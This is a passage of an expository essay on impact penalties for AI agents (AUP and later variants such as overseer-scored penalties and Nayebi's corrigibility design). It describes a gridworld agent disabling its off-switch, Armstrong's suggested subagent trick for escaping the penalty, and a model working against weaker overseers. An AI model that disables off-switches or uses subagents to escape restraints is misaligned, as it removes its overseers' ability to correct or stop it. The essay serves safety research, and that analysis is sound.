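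Here $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_0$ the state after a no-op. The formula leaves out immediate reward so that the agent can earn it without a penalty as long as its prospects don't improve. The divisor is the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, so even a small gain can bring a large penalty. This matters for an agent so capable that few actions change its prospects much. In the Correction gridworld, the agent with this penalty disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier model-free agent did so for any λ up to 1.

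The new penalty no longer protects the vase. If the robot's reward is 1 for every step outside, going straight raises its attainable utility from 9 to 10, and so does leaving through the door after going around. The robot incurs the same penalty on either route, but a step later if it goes around. With reward and penalty combined, the longer route is worth 0.9 times the shorter one at every λ. So the robot either breaks the vase or, if λ is above 8.1, stays in the room. The auxiliary goals were there to detect that the vase had broken, which a goal that ignores the vase can't do.

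Readers also doubted that the penalty would restrain a capable agent. Stuart Armstrong, who had found ways around several earlier impact penalties, suggested that an agent could build a subagent with the same goal, which would then cripple the first agent so that nothing it did made any difference. Every action by the first agent would then have the same value as doing nothing, so the penalty would disappear while the subagent pursued the goal without restraint. Turner questioned whether the first agent would have a reason to do this, but he thought there was a significant chance that no clean version of the penalty existed. Another reader pointed out, and Turner agreed, that the penalty discourages reasonable long-term plans even if they involve no general resources. An agent might keep repeating an action that yields a small reward now because preparing for something better would count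 as a gain in ability.

In the same discussion, Turner said he also worked on POWER because people had been uneasy that the original AUP relied on instrumental convergence, which might not be real. He set out to prove when it occurs. The theory thus supported an assumption of the original AUP, which Turner was already trying to replace. The own-goal version doesn't rely on that assumption.

### Penalties without attainable utility

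More recent methods keep the shape of AUP's penalty and replace what it measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* points out that AUP, besides offering no guarantee and no rule for choosing λ, requires optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal. These are hard to obtain for a language model writing code. The proposed replacement is a set of *overseers*, each of which gives every possible action a score. An overseer can be a smaller model, a safety rule or anything else that produces a number. The penalty is

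$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|,$$

where $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0$ is a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

After each action, the system adjusts λ by adding η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to undo one violation. If a high enough λ reliably prevents harm, the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on a modified set of programming problems, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that was working against them. In text-based games, the method reduced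 ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. Violation rates in both settings closely matched the targets.

This guarantee solves a different problem from the one in the iterated game. It limits how often harm occurs, and λ adjusts to a harm only if somebody observes it. Unless the measure of harm distinguishes them, smashing an irreplaceable machine counts as one violation, the same as a mistake the designers could correct the next day. The paper still motivates AUP with the old hypothesis that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably have large effects on the true one. But its guarantee doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because λ adjusts to harm that has actually happened.

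*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses AUP in a design for agents that accept correction. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. For the fourth, Nayebi adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe the state directly. The expected auxiliary scores are calculated from the agent's beliefs before and after it acts, and the penalty is the average change in those scores.

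These scores describe the state itself, not how well the agent could do from there. This makes a large difference in the robot's room. Under random goals A and B, going straight changes the score by 0.2 and 0.6, averaging 0.4, while going around changes it by 0.5 under both, so this version penalizes the careful route more. It also treats reversible and irreversible steps alike unless someone builds reversibility into the scores. Nayebi does this for the off-switch, with a score of 1 if the switch would work and 0 if it wouldn't. His no-op also leaves the world unchanged, so a conveyor belt that moves by itself would count as impact.

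Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities will wait for approval in a game with one decision, and gives a bound on the probability of failure over many decisions. The bound applies only if each safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four priority weights. The margin for limiting impact is at most the fourth weight, which is the smallest of those four, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, whereas AUP's gridworld agents used a γ of 0.996.

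For language models, Nayebi suggests replacing the auxiliary scores with distances between a model's internal representations, which take little compute to calculate. He expects that agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data than models that hold short conversations. A distance between representations measures how much the model's own description of the situation has changed, so the result depends on that description. This brings back the problem that Amodei and colleagues had found with penalizing change.
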